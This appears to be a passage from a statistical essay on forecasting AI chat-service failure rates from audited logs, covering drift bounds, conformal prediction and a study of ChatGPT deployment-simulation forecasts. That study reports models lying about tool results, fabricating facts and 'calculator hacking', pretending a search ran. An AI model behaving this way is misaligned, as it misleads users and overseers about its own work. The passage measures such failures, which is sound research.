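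The usual formula does not account for this. An auditor who graded the whole log and treated its inputs as independent draws from the process would calculate an error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), or 0.001 percentage points, for both versions. The sample of 3,000 would not help much either. It would contain about three failures in either version, and even if only ten users had failures, the three would come from three different people about 72% of the time.

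The problem is worse if one person wrote all 10,000 failing inputs. If such people turn up at an average of one a month, December has a 37% chance of having none and a 26% chance of having two or more, which would put the failure rate at 0.2% or higher. The standard deviation of the monthly rate is then 0.1 percentage points, and a forecast from 3,000 replies would have an error of about 0.15 percentage points, more than two and a half times the 0.058-point error for November.

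Survey statisticians met this problem in health research, where they want to learn about a disease rather than about the patients on one year's list. The finite population correction, which reduces the error to zero for a complete count, is appropriate only for questions about the listed patients. Under simple random sampling, many researchers who study the disease leave the correction out, and Korn and Graubard (1998), in *Variance Estimation for Superpopulation Parameters*, confirm that this gives the right answer if the superpopulation is simple.

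Graubard and Korn (2002), in *Inference for Superpopulation Parameters Using Sample Surveys*, find that the standard formulas can dramatically understate the variability of a superpopulation when a survey samples in clusters, such as hospitals, even if it reaches only a small fraction of the patients. An AI audit could have this problem if it took three inputs from every user in November's log. Because all of November's users would be in the sample, the standard formula would include no uncertainty about which users happened to turn up. That uncertainty may be the largest part of the error in a claim about December. The auditor might overlook it and think that the finite population correction hardly mattered, because the audit would grade only a tiny share of the inputs.

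Dependence can also be hard to detect. In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, Berk and Freedman (2001) simulated probation officers who become stricter after citing someone for a violation. The chance of a citation was 50% if the previous person had received one and 10% otherwise. For 100 cases with 17 citations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.038, but the correct figure was 0.058. In a second simulation, the officer compared each person with one of the previous four cases, picked at random. The correct standard error rose to 0.062, about 60% above the formula's result, but the correlation between consecutive cases fell from about 0.40 to 0.12, so a researcher checking for dependence would probably have missed it. A script that sends the same request a thousand times would create much stronger dependence than either simulation.

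### One lot or a production line

Manufacturers and their customers have long had to separate the two questions because they have different interests in the same sample. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests some items from a batch of goods, called a lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot according to how many are defective. An operating characteristic curve plots the chance that a lot passes against the defect rate. The manual for SAS, a statistics program, distinguishes two types of curve. Type A treats the sample as coming from a single finite lot and uses the hypergeometric distribution. Type B treats it as coming from a series of lots, or from the process that makes them, and uses the binomial distribution, which gives every item the same independent chance of being defective.

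ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1985) builds the distinction into its rules. Procedure A is for a supplier and a customer who both regard the lot in isolation, and it calculates both sides' risks from a finite lot. Procedure B is for a supplier who regards the lot as one of a continuing series and a customer who regards it in isolation. It calculates the customer's risk from the finite lot and the supplier's risk from the process because, according to the standard, a manufacturer cares about all of its production and an individual customer only about the lot that arrived. Procedure A applies unless the contract names procedure B.

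The curves differ visibly for small lots. Under the rule "accept if 3,000 items contain no failures", a lot of 10,000 items with ten failures (0.1%) passes 2.8% of the time, while samples from a process with a 0.1% failure rate pass 5.0% of the time. For a lot of ten million with the same failure rate, both figures are 5.0%, so a reader cannot tell from them which question the inspector has answered. The binomial curve also assumes a constant failure rate, so using it does not support step 3.

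When buyers inspect a continuing series of lots, the consequences of each inspection give them further protection. ISO (1999) says its scheme for series is meant to put economic and psychological pressure on the supplier, through rejected lots, to keep the average quality of the process up. Switching rules tighten the inspection when quality falls, and can lead the customer to refuse to continue. In the 1985 standard, ISO complained that companies used single sampling plans from that scheme in isolation and still claimed the protection that applies to a series. An auditor makes the same mistake by sampling one month of AI traffic and announcing a failure rate for the system.

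A customer who accepts a lot of bolts then uses those bolts, so knowing about the lot is enough. Logged replies are different because users have already received all of them by the time an auditor samples November's log. The certificate can show whether the company kept a promise about November or owes anybody compensation, but future users are like customers waiting for a lot that the factory has not made yet.

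### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

A similar problem arises in AI testing, where a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, can describe either performance on those questions or some wider ability. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the American standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The second definition makes the set a sample from a superpopulation.

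The researchers tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of the two accuracies were similar, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they include the chance involved in choosing the benchmark's questions. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The common method of averaging the scores and dividing their standard deviation by √*n* gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. That interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is defined for a fixed set of questions.

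The study also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question, much as *T* is separate from *S*. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on the table problems than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from question to question. Running a model more times on the same table problems would make its score on those problems more precise but leave most of the uncertainty about new ones, just as grading more of November's traffic does little to reduce uncertainty about December's.

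Generalized accuracy describes a superpopulation of questions like the ones in the benchmark, in roughly the same mixture, so it is still not a forecast of performance for real users. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the 22 models were much less accurate on chemistry than on physics or biology. A service whose users mostly ask about chemistry could have far lower accuracy than the generalized figure, even if that figure is correct. An auditor of logged traffic starts from a better position because the inputs come from real users, but a claim about "inputs similar to November's" applies to December only if December's inputs are similar.

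### Is the superpopulation a fiction?

Berk and Freedman think that most talk of superpopulations hides a gap in the argument. A researcher with data that nobody selected at random imagines a population from which the data could have been a random sample. Nobody can examine this population, which is defined only as whatever the data represent. Berk and Freedman call such populations "convenient fictions" and conclude that inferences about them are imaginary too.

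Berk and Freedman's main example is a survey of women living in a shelter for victims of domestic violence. If the shelter's staff want to know how many current residents intend to seek a restraining order, they can count them without any statistical inference. A claim about future residents needs much more. Family violence is seasonal, so the chance of admission changes over the year, and staff who have had trouble with one kind of resident may stop admitting similar women. The people who run an AI service similarly ban users and change the model, often in response to the failures that an auditor would count. Berk and Freedman would accept the use of an imaginary population only if researchers could specify the processes involved and explain why those processes would produce the equivalent of a random sample.

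Their criticism applies to the inference from the log to the process, not to the certificate for November, which rests on inputs the auditor drew at random from a real list. Careful sampling within November does not remove the problem, because nobody chose November at random from the months in which the service will run, and it was used because it was the latest one available.

The case for superpopulations starts from the fact that people usually want to know about more than the units in the list. Graubard and Korn say this of scientific work in general, and it is also true of the chat service. A company that refuses to forecast still has to decide whether to leave the system running in December. If it does so because November went well, it has relied on step 3 without writing it down, whereas critics could challenge a stated model. Gelman makes a similar case from his work with Gary King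 on complete sets of data. They turned the seemingly philosophical question of what inference could mean when a researcher has observed an entire population into a technical one about variances within and between years.

This reply works only if somebody measures the variances. Including *T* in a formula but setting it to zero is no better than leaving it out. A wrong model can also become more misleading as the data grow. *Sample survey theory and methods* notes that estimates that depend entirely on a model can perform poorly in large samples if the model is wrong. A bigger sample reduces the error the auditor reports but not the error from the model, so the report looks more precise without being more accurate about December.

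Berk and Freedman are right about step 3 as auditors would usually use it, applying the usual formula without defining the process. But a forecaster can try to meet their condition, which is that researchers specify the process and defend it. "November and December are alike" is too vague to test. A forecaster could instead assume that the model version will not change, the same business customers will account for most of the traffic, and monthly failure rates will vary with a standard deviation of about 0.05 percentage points. This assumption can turn out to be false, and an auditor can check parts of it before December begins.

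If the service kept its October log, the auditor can also test the model by forecasting November using only the model and a sample of that log, then comparing the forecast with November's sample. A miss well beyond the stated error would be strong evidence against the model. A single accurate forecast would mean little, since a model with *T* set to zero will also be accurate whenever two neighbouring months happen to be alike. A run of accurate forecasts would be real evidence for the model, but only about the kinds of change that occurred in those months.

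## Drift in traffic the log already covers

Even if every kind of request made in December was also made in November, the failure rate can differ between the two months because of drift. Drift is any change over time in the inputs, the system or the resulting failure rate.

Drift can come from a change in the mix of inputs. The service might get more homework questions in December because students have exams. If the model fails more often on homework than on other questions, the overall failure rate rises, even though the model does as well as before on each kind of question.

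The system can also change. The company may release a new model, edit the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every conversation) or switch to another search tool. Users could then send exactly what they sent in November and get worse replies.

Finally, the same reply to the same input can deserve a different verdict later. If a regulator withdraws a painkiller on 1 December, a reply that recommends it is fine in November but a failure in December, even though the model and the grader's instructions haven't changed.

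Machine-learning researchers call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the relation between an input and its outcome doesn't, as with the homework questions. Concept shift is a change in that relation, as with the new model and the withdrawn painkiller. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses this scheme, which comes from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, and notes that some concept shifts leave the distribution of unlabelled data unchanged. An auditor who looked only at what users typed would miss such a shift.

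### Feedback from the system to its users

An AI system can change the traffic it receives. *Performative Prediction* (2020) formalized this effect for predictive models in general. A forecast of road congestion, for example, may alter that congestion by sending drivers onto other roads.

Chat users adapt too. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that people reword their prompts to get better replies and use a model less after seeing it make mistakes. This drop in use can lower the failure rate without any improvement in the system. Suppose 80% of inputs are about coding, with a failure rate of 0.05%, and 20% are about health, with a failure rate of 0.30%. The overall rate is 0.10%. If disappointed users stop sending half of the health questions, the overall rate drops to about 0.08%.

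New models can also change how people write. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found in a large collection of real chat logs that users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 went back to experimenting with their phrasing, though such data cannot establish the cause. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from spelling out the requested action to letting the model infer it.

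*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models each round's data as depending partly on the system's own effect and partly on outside causes such as seasons and policy changes, with a number that sets their relative strength. An auditor would find that number hard to estimate from one log. For example, if health questions halve in December, users may have lost trust in the service, or a November flu outbreak may have ended.

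### How far a new mix can move the rate

Divide the inputs into kinds. Let *p*(*k*) be the share of kind *k* in November, *q*(*k*) its share in December and *r*(*k*) the probability that it fails, and assume that *r*(*k*) is the same in both months. Each month's failure rate is the sum of share times failure probability over all kinds, so

December rate − November rate = Σ (*q*(*k*) − *p*(*k*)) × *r*(*k*)

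The failure rate rises most if every kind of input that becomes more common always fails and every kind that becomes less common never does. The rise then equals the sum of the increases in share. This sum is the total variation distance between the two mixes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Here, the event is that an input belongs to one of the kinds that become more common.

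Increases and decreases in share must balance, so the distance is also half the sum of the absolute changes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, use it to measure how a language model's answers change when the prompt changes.

December's failure rate is therefore at most November's plus the total variation distance. With November's limit of 0.1% and a distance of 1%, December's limit is about 1.1%, ignoring the small gap between a recorded rate and the underlying one. The failure rate can reach this limit. Suppose 9,979 of November's inputs, the most that the certificate allows, were requests for a feature that always fails, and everything else worked. If 100,000 more such requests replace ordinary ones in December, 109,979 of the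 10,000,000 inputs fail, or 1.1%.

If the failure probabilities also change, from *r*(*k*) to *r*′(*k*), the difference between the months gains a second term:

Σ *q*(*k*) × (*r*′(*k*) − *r*(*k*))

This is the average change in failure probability over December's inputs. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a bound for trained classifiers with the same two terms, the total variation distance and the average gap between the old and new labelling rules. A faulty new model could push the second term close to 100% even if users kept asking exactly the same questions.

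### Why limits on rare failures break so easily

The distance is added to the limit, so it does the most damage to a limit that was small to begin with:

| Distance between the months | December limit if November's is 10% | December limit if November's is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 10.01% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 15% | 5.1% |

A distance of 1% raises the first limit by a tenth and the second from 0.1% to 1.1%. Grading more of November's replies hardly helps, since a clean sample ten times as large lowers December's limit only to 1.01%. To keep December's limit at 0.2%, the auditor would have to know that the kinds of input that grew together gained no more than 10,000 inputs out of 10,000,000, and one customer's script could send 10,000 in an afternoon.

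The distance is also hard to measure, because it depends on what counts as a kind. Hardly any conversation repeats word for word, so if each exact conversation is its own kind, the distance between two months is close to 100%. Broad topics give a much smaller distance, but they make it less plausible that failure probabilities stay constant, because the mix within a topic can change. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing both distributions' probability densities.

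If no kind of input becomes more than *B* times as common, December's rate is at most *B* times November's. Pournaderi (2026) discusses this bound and ways to improve on it in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. Suppose November's rate is 0.1%, and half of the traffic then grows by 20% while the other half shrinks by 20%. The distance is 10%, so the additive limit is 10.1%, but *B* is 1.2, so the multiplicative limit is 0.12%.

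The multiplicative limit is loose when a small group grows quickly. In Pournaderi's main example, a group grows from 0.05% of the population to about 1%. This makes *B* about 21 and the multiplicative limit 2.1%, compared with an additive limit of 1.1%. The auditor can use whichever limit is lower, but *B* has to hold for every kind of input, including those too rare to notice. Pournaderi points out that the largest ratio in a set of data is not guaranteed to be the true maximum.

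### Reweighting by topic

Both bounds allow for the worst case. If the auditor knows how the mix changed, they can calculate an estimate for December directly. Take the service with two topics again, and suppose that the auditor graded all of November's replies and that health grows to half of the traffic:

| Topic | November share | Failure rate | December share | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
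| Coding | 80% | 0.05% | 50% | 0.625 |
| Health | 20% | 0.30% | 50% | 2.5 |

The auditor multiplies each topic's failure rate by its December share and adds the results, which gives 0.025% + 0.15% = 0.175%. Equivalently, they can weight each November input by its topic's December share divided by its November share. The total variation distance between the November and December topic mixes is 30%, so the upper bound based on that distance would have been 30.1%.

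This estimate assumes that the model fails on each topic as often in December as in November, that every December topic also occurs in the log, and that the auditor sorts inputs into topics the same way in both months. The first assumption can fail even if the model stays the same, for instance if health questions move from diet to drug doses. Pollsters ran into this problem before the 2015 British election. Elliott and Valliant describe how the polls used population totals for age, sex, region, social grade and working status to set quotas and weights. An inquiry concluded that the samples were unrepresentative and that the adjustments had not fixed them.

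Weighting also makes a sample less informative. Among 3,000 random draws from November, about 2,400 would be about coding and 600 about health. A popular rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

where *w* is the weight of each graded input. The result here is 1,920. If the sample has no failures, even that is too optimistic, because any failures the auditor missed might all be about health, where each counts 2.5 times. The December limit is then 2.5 × 0.1% = 0.25%, the same as from 1,200 unweighted clean replies. An auditor who had known December's shares in advance could have drawn 1,500 inputs from each topic, and a clean sample would have given a limit of 0.1%.

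In November, the auditor doesn't know December's shares but can give a range for the failure rate, such as 0.10% to 0.175% if health makes up between 20% and 50% of the traffic. If the rates within topics stay constant, no mix of the two topics can fail more than 0.30% of the time, the rate for health alone. At the end of December, the auditor can estimate the month's failure rate by counting the topics, without grading any replies, but by then the month is over.

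The choice of assumption can affect the estimate far more than the shares do. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) compares covariate shift with prior probability shift, in which the proportions of the outcomes change but the inputs within each outcome keep the same distribution. About 60% of November's failures and 20% of its successes were about health. If those percentages stayed fixed while health grew to half of the traffic, about 75% of December's replies would have to be failures. The same data therefore give an estimate of 0.175% under covariate shift and 75% under prior probability shift. The paper notes that nobody can know beforehand which kind of shift has occurred, and recommends assuming prior probability shift when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. In a chat service the question comes before the reply, so 0.175% is much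 more believable.

### Conformal prediction when the data change

Conformal prediction methods put a range around a prediction so that the true value falls inside it with a stated probability, called the coverage. Suppose a grader gives every reply a harm score, and the company wants a threshold that the next reply's score has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The basic method sorts *n* past scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. If past and future scores are exchangeable, the next score is equally likely to take any place in the order, so the threshold has at least 90% coverage.

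Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted this to a changed mix of traffic. They weight each past score by how common its input is in the new traffic divided by how common it was in the old. They weight the new input the same way and treat its unknown score as infinite. The threshold is the score at which the running total of weights, starting from the lowest score, reaches 90% of the total weight. This restores the 90% guarantee if the relation between inputs and scores is unchanged and the user supplies the correct ratios.

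The user can estimate the ratios from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability *c* of being new, the weight is *c*/(1 − *c*). Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 NASA measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, over 5,000 random splits of the data. The ordinary method's coverage was 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting brought it back to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones. But each input had only five numerical features, and estimating the ratios for whole conversations would be much harder.

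The 90% here is an average over all the past samples the user might have drawn, so it means something different from the 95% in November's certificate. Pournaderi notes that with a large sample of continuous scores and no shift, the threshold a user actually gets falls short of the target about half the time. Pournaderi adds a safety margin so that the threshold from a single sample meets the target with a stated confidence.

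The margin depends on an effective sample size, which in the worst case is the real size divided by *B*. Pournaderi shows that *B* can often be replaced by a smaller number, the average ratio over the part of the new population where the ratio is highest. That part's share of the new population equals the permitted error rate. In the example of the fast-growing group, this average is 5.2 for an error rate of 5%, much lower than 21. For an error rate of 0.1%, that part lies entirely inside the growing group, so the average is 21 again and 3,000 graded replies have an effective sample size of about 143.

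Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do not assume any particular kind of shift. The user chooses the weights in advance, for example by giving recent observations more weight. The loss of coverage is then at most

Σ *wᵢ* × *dᵢ* / (1 + Σ *wᵢ*)

Here *dᵢ* is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of data and the same sequence with observation *i* and the new one swapped. The bound holds for any data, but it is useful only if there is reason to think the distances are small for the heavily weighted observations.

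If independent observations drift by at most 0.01% from one to the next, and each counts 99% as much as the one after it, coverage falls by at most 2 percentage points. A 90% target then becomes 88% at worst, but at a 99.9% target the same loss would allow 21 times as many errors. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that an additive loss can be substantial when the permitted error rate is very low. These weights also add up to only about 100 observations, too few to set a finite threshold at 99.9%.

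The method worked well in their tests, which had a 90% coverage target. On Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, coverage was 85.2% with the ordinary method and 89.0% with the weighted version. When the researchers shuffled the data, the ordinary method's coverage rose to 89.9%, which confirms that changes over time had caused the shortfall. In simulations with sudden changes, weighting raised coverage from 83.5% to 88.4%. Weighting helps only once some data from after the change have arrived, so giving late November more weight than early November does not protect an auditor against a new model introduced on 1 December.

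*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound by replacing the total variation distance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the chance of a value falling below some threshold. In one of its examples, the earlier bound allows a 200% loss of coverage, so it guarantees nothing, while the new bound still supports an interval with 90% coverage. For pass-or-fail verdicts the two distances are equal, so the new bound is no tighter for failure rates.

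### What ungraded inputs cannot reveal

Once December begins, the auditor has November's graded replies and a growing pile of December inputs that nobody has graded. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied the equivalent problem for a learning algorithm that has labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled examples from another. They considered three assumptions about the two distributions:

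1. The unlabelled inputs have similar distributions.
2. Some classifier in a known, limited class has a low error on both.
3. Identical inputs have the same labels in both (covariate shift).

Earlier work had shown that the first two together are enough for learning. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the third cannot replace either.

An example shows why it cannot replace the second. Points are packed closely along a line and numbered in order. The training data contain only odd-numbered points, all labeled 0. The test data contain only even-numbered points, which are all labeled 0 in one version of the example and all labeled 1 in the other. Any stretch of the line holds nearly equal shares of the two distributions, so the distance the researchers use to compare them is small. Covariate shift holds in both versions because no point occurs in both sets. An algorithm receives the same data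 in both versions, and its two error rates add up to 100%, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Giving the even-numbered points a tiny weight in the training data would not solve the problem. Real conversations are a little like these points, since almost every December conversation differs slightly from all of November's.

Reweighting can even increase error. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks with the same labelled training distribution and the same unlabelled test distribution. Compared with ordinary training, reweighting reduces the test error from 100% to nearly zero on one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% on the other.

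These theorems are about learning a classifier, while an auditor wants to estimate how often an existing system fails. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for that case. If the classifier can be any function, its accuracy on new data can be estimated only when the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine the distribution of the new labels for every input. Reweighting by topic meets this condition only by assuming that each topic's failure rate stays the same.

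Ungraded inputs are still useful for measuring a change in the mix. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings in which a large unlabelled sample from the new distribution reduces the labelled sample needed to its ordinary size. But a faulty model update changes only the labels. For that kind of change, *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data shows which of two rules carries over to the new distribution.

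### Newer results

The theory from 2025 and 2026 sharpens these limits without removing them. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a standard bound for a classifier that moves from training data to test data:

test error ≤ training error + discrepancy + *λ*

The discrepancy measures how much more often the classifier disagrees with some member of a reference class on the test inputs than on the training inputs. Estimating it requires only unlabelled data. The last term, *λ*, is the smallest sum of training and test errors that any member of the class achieves.

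Stavropoulos shows that a different training objective removes the first term, apart from a small tolerance. If the training error is 5%, the discrepancy 2% and *λ* 6%, the bound falls from 13% to about 8%. But *λ* is unavoidable in the worst case, and estimating it generally requires test labels.

Another approach, testable learning with distribution shift, lets the algorithm either output a classifier with a guarantee or reject the task because it has detected a shift. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this to neural networks and makes no assumptions about the test distribution. An auditor could similarly decline to forecast when December's inputs look too different from November's. That would guard against some changes in the mix of inputs, but it would miss a new model that gave worse answers to the same questions. The guarantee for classifiers has the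 same weakness, since it allows for an error of *λ*.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calculate how many new labels are needed to fill the gap. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, which should include the right one at a stated rate for each class. If the shift is unrestricted, even unlimited unlabelled inputs cannot determine the right thresholds, because two cases with the same inputs can need different thresholds. A method without new labels has to return needlessly large sets in one case to meet those rates in both.

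They solve this by labelling a sample of the new data. With ten classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the procedure needs at least 57 labelled examples of each class before it can set a finite threshold. For 99.9% coverage it needs 5,989 of each, about twice the 2,995 clean replies behind November's 0.1% limit, because the procedure allows each class only a 0.25% risk of error.

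## How well past traffic has predicted later failure rates

The bounds on drift allow for the worst case. To learn how far failure rates usually move, an auditor needs past forecasts that have been checked against the results. Williams and colleagues provide some for ChatGPT, from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Election polls offer a much longer record of a similar problem, since people use a sample of voters to predict a later vote.

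### Replaying old conversations

The ChatGPT study tested a method called deployment simulation, which forecasts a model's failure rates before its release. The researchers draw random user messages from the current model's traffic. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader checks the new replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. The forecast for each kind of failure is the share of replies in which the grader finds it. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's real traffic.

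The study covered four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which allowed three forecasts for each kind of failure. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.2, then compared the forecasts with about 700,000 real conversations from 7 to 21 days after the release. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026 and the GPT-5.4 conversations began on 12 March, so the forecasts had to hold across a gap of nearly six weeks as well as a change of model. Both sets of conversations went through the same filters, which excluded business accounts, among other things.

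Replay assumes that people will have the same conversations with the new model as they had with the old one. It also covers only one reply per conversation, so it misses how users respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

### Scoring the forecasts

The study's simplest measure of error, the error factor, is the larger of the forecast and the real rate, divided by the smaller. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error factor of 2 whether the real rate is 20 or 5. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers calculated the rate for *K* failures in *N* replies as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1).

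Their formal tests used the negative log-likelihood. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader then marks *K* of *N* real replies, the score is

−( *K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*) ) / *N*

A lower score means the result was less surprising given the forecast. Common failures dominate this score, because an error of a factor of two adds about a hundred times as much to it for a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs three times.

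The researchers compared replay with two simpler methods. The first used the previous model's failure rates as the forecast. The second converted the new model's score on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts into a forecast, using the scores and actual failure rates of three earlier models. This second method covered only nine kinds of disallowed content.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Most of the 60 forecasts fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. OpenAI's summary gives a median error factor of 1.5 and says that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

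| Kind of failure | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate under GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for the rate of this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, and the rate tripled when it was predicted to fall. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

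Replay predicted whether a rate would rise or fall better than Challenging Prompts did. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay got 12 of 13 directions right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Replay's one miss was sexual content, which it predicted would decline but which became more common with GPT-5.2. With smaller changes included, replay got 20 of 27 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

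Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so a forecaster who knew only which failures were common and which were rare would also have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for the old GPT-5.2 rates.

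### Assuming that nothing changes

The comparison with the previous rates matters most for the November audit, because applying November's limit to December also assumes that the failure rate will stay the same. Replay scored better than the previous rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers' test gave a *p*-value of 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, replay would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

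Replay's two large misses, on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, outweighed its gain from predicting the jump in lying about tools. The researchers add that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which favours a forecast of no change. Replay had a smaller error factor than the old rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

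The old rates alone were decent forecasts, with a median error factor of about 1.5, the same as for replay. Thirteen of the 20 were within a factor of 2. The largest error was for extremism, a factor of about 5. Chance may account for much of that error, since a rate of 0.9 per 100,000 means only about two cases in the study's 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

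The total failure rate changed less than the rates for individual kinds of failure. The sum of all 20 rates, which counts a reply twice if it failed in two ways, rose 20%, from about 1,206 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 1,444 for GPT-5.4. Over the same period, lying about tools tripled and unnecessary requests for confirmation fell by more than half. An auditor who uses one broad definition of failure can therefore expect a more stable rate than one who tracks a single kind, but a stable total can hide a large increase in a serious kind of failure.

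Persistence can't anticipate a new kind of failure. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found no sign of it in GPT-5's replies, but they found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have detected it before GPT-5.1's release. This is one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how many other new failures such a search would catch.

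### Changed traffic and imperfect replay

A replay forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the real model works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4's replay of its own conversations. Let *A* be the failure rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations, *B* the rate when it replays its own, and *C* its real rate. Then

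*A*/*C* = (*A*/*B*) × (*B*/*C*)

The ratio *A*/*B* measures the effect of changed traffic, because the model and the replay software are the same in both. *B*/*C* measures the effect of imperfect replay, because the conversations come from the same deployment. The two effects can cancel, so if using old conversations halves the estimated failure rate and the replay software doubles it, the forecast is exactly right despite both errors.

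Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors, probably including the one for calculator hacking. With perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers had expected changes in traffic to matter more. They regard the result as good news because engineers can improve the replay software but can't stop users from changing their behavior.

An auditor who grades recorded replies avoids replay error, so the figure of 2.5 is a useful estimate of the effect that changed traffic alone can have over several weeks. It is far smaller than the theoretical worst case, where moving 1% of the traffic can raise a failure rate from 0.1% to 1.1%. But it covers only 20 kinds of failure and one pair of periods, and it comes from the same imperfect replay. If the replay software suppressed calculator hacking, replaying two sets of conversations could not show how much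 the change in traffic affected that failure.

The split also helps to explain individual changes. GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. When GPT-5.2's conversations were replayed with the new model, it lied in 198 per 100,000, close to the 207 that followed in real use. Most of the increase therefore probably came from the new model rather than from changes in what users asked.

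### Weeks under the same model

For the median kind of failure, weekly rates varied more within a single model's deployment than between one deployment and the next. For the quarter of failure kinds that varied most, the larger changes came between deployments. The analysis excluded GPT-5.4 because its two weeks of data covered too little of its deployment.

Williams and colleagues warn that this comparison is confounded because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in use. Some of the variation "within a deployment" therefore comes from changes to the system, which is a problem for anyone trying to measure the effect of users alone. It matters less for an auditor forecasting December's failure rate, since the company may edit the system prompt in December too.

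Chance probably adds to the weekly variation. The study's roughly 200,000 GPT-5 conversations span about 14 weeks. If the weekly rates came from those conversations, a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice in a typical week, and its measured rate could easily double or drop to zero without any change in the true rate. Excluding weeks with unusually small samples, as the researchers did, would not remove this noise.

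Taken at face value, the weekly figures suggest that recent data predicts later failure rates better. The researchers had sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of conversation and even out seasonal effects, but they now think the latest traffic might have worked better. The figures are also evidence against assuming that two months are alike just because the model version is the same.

### Changes to the preregistration

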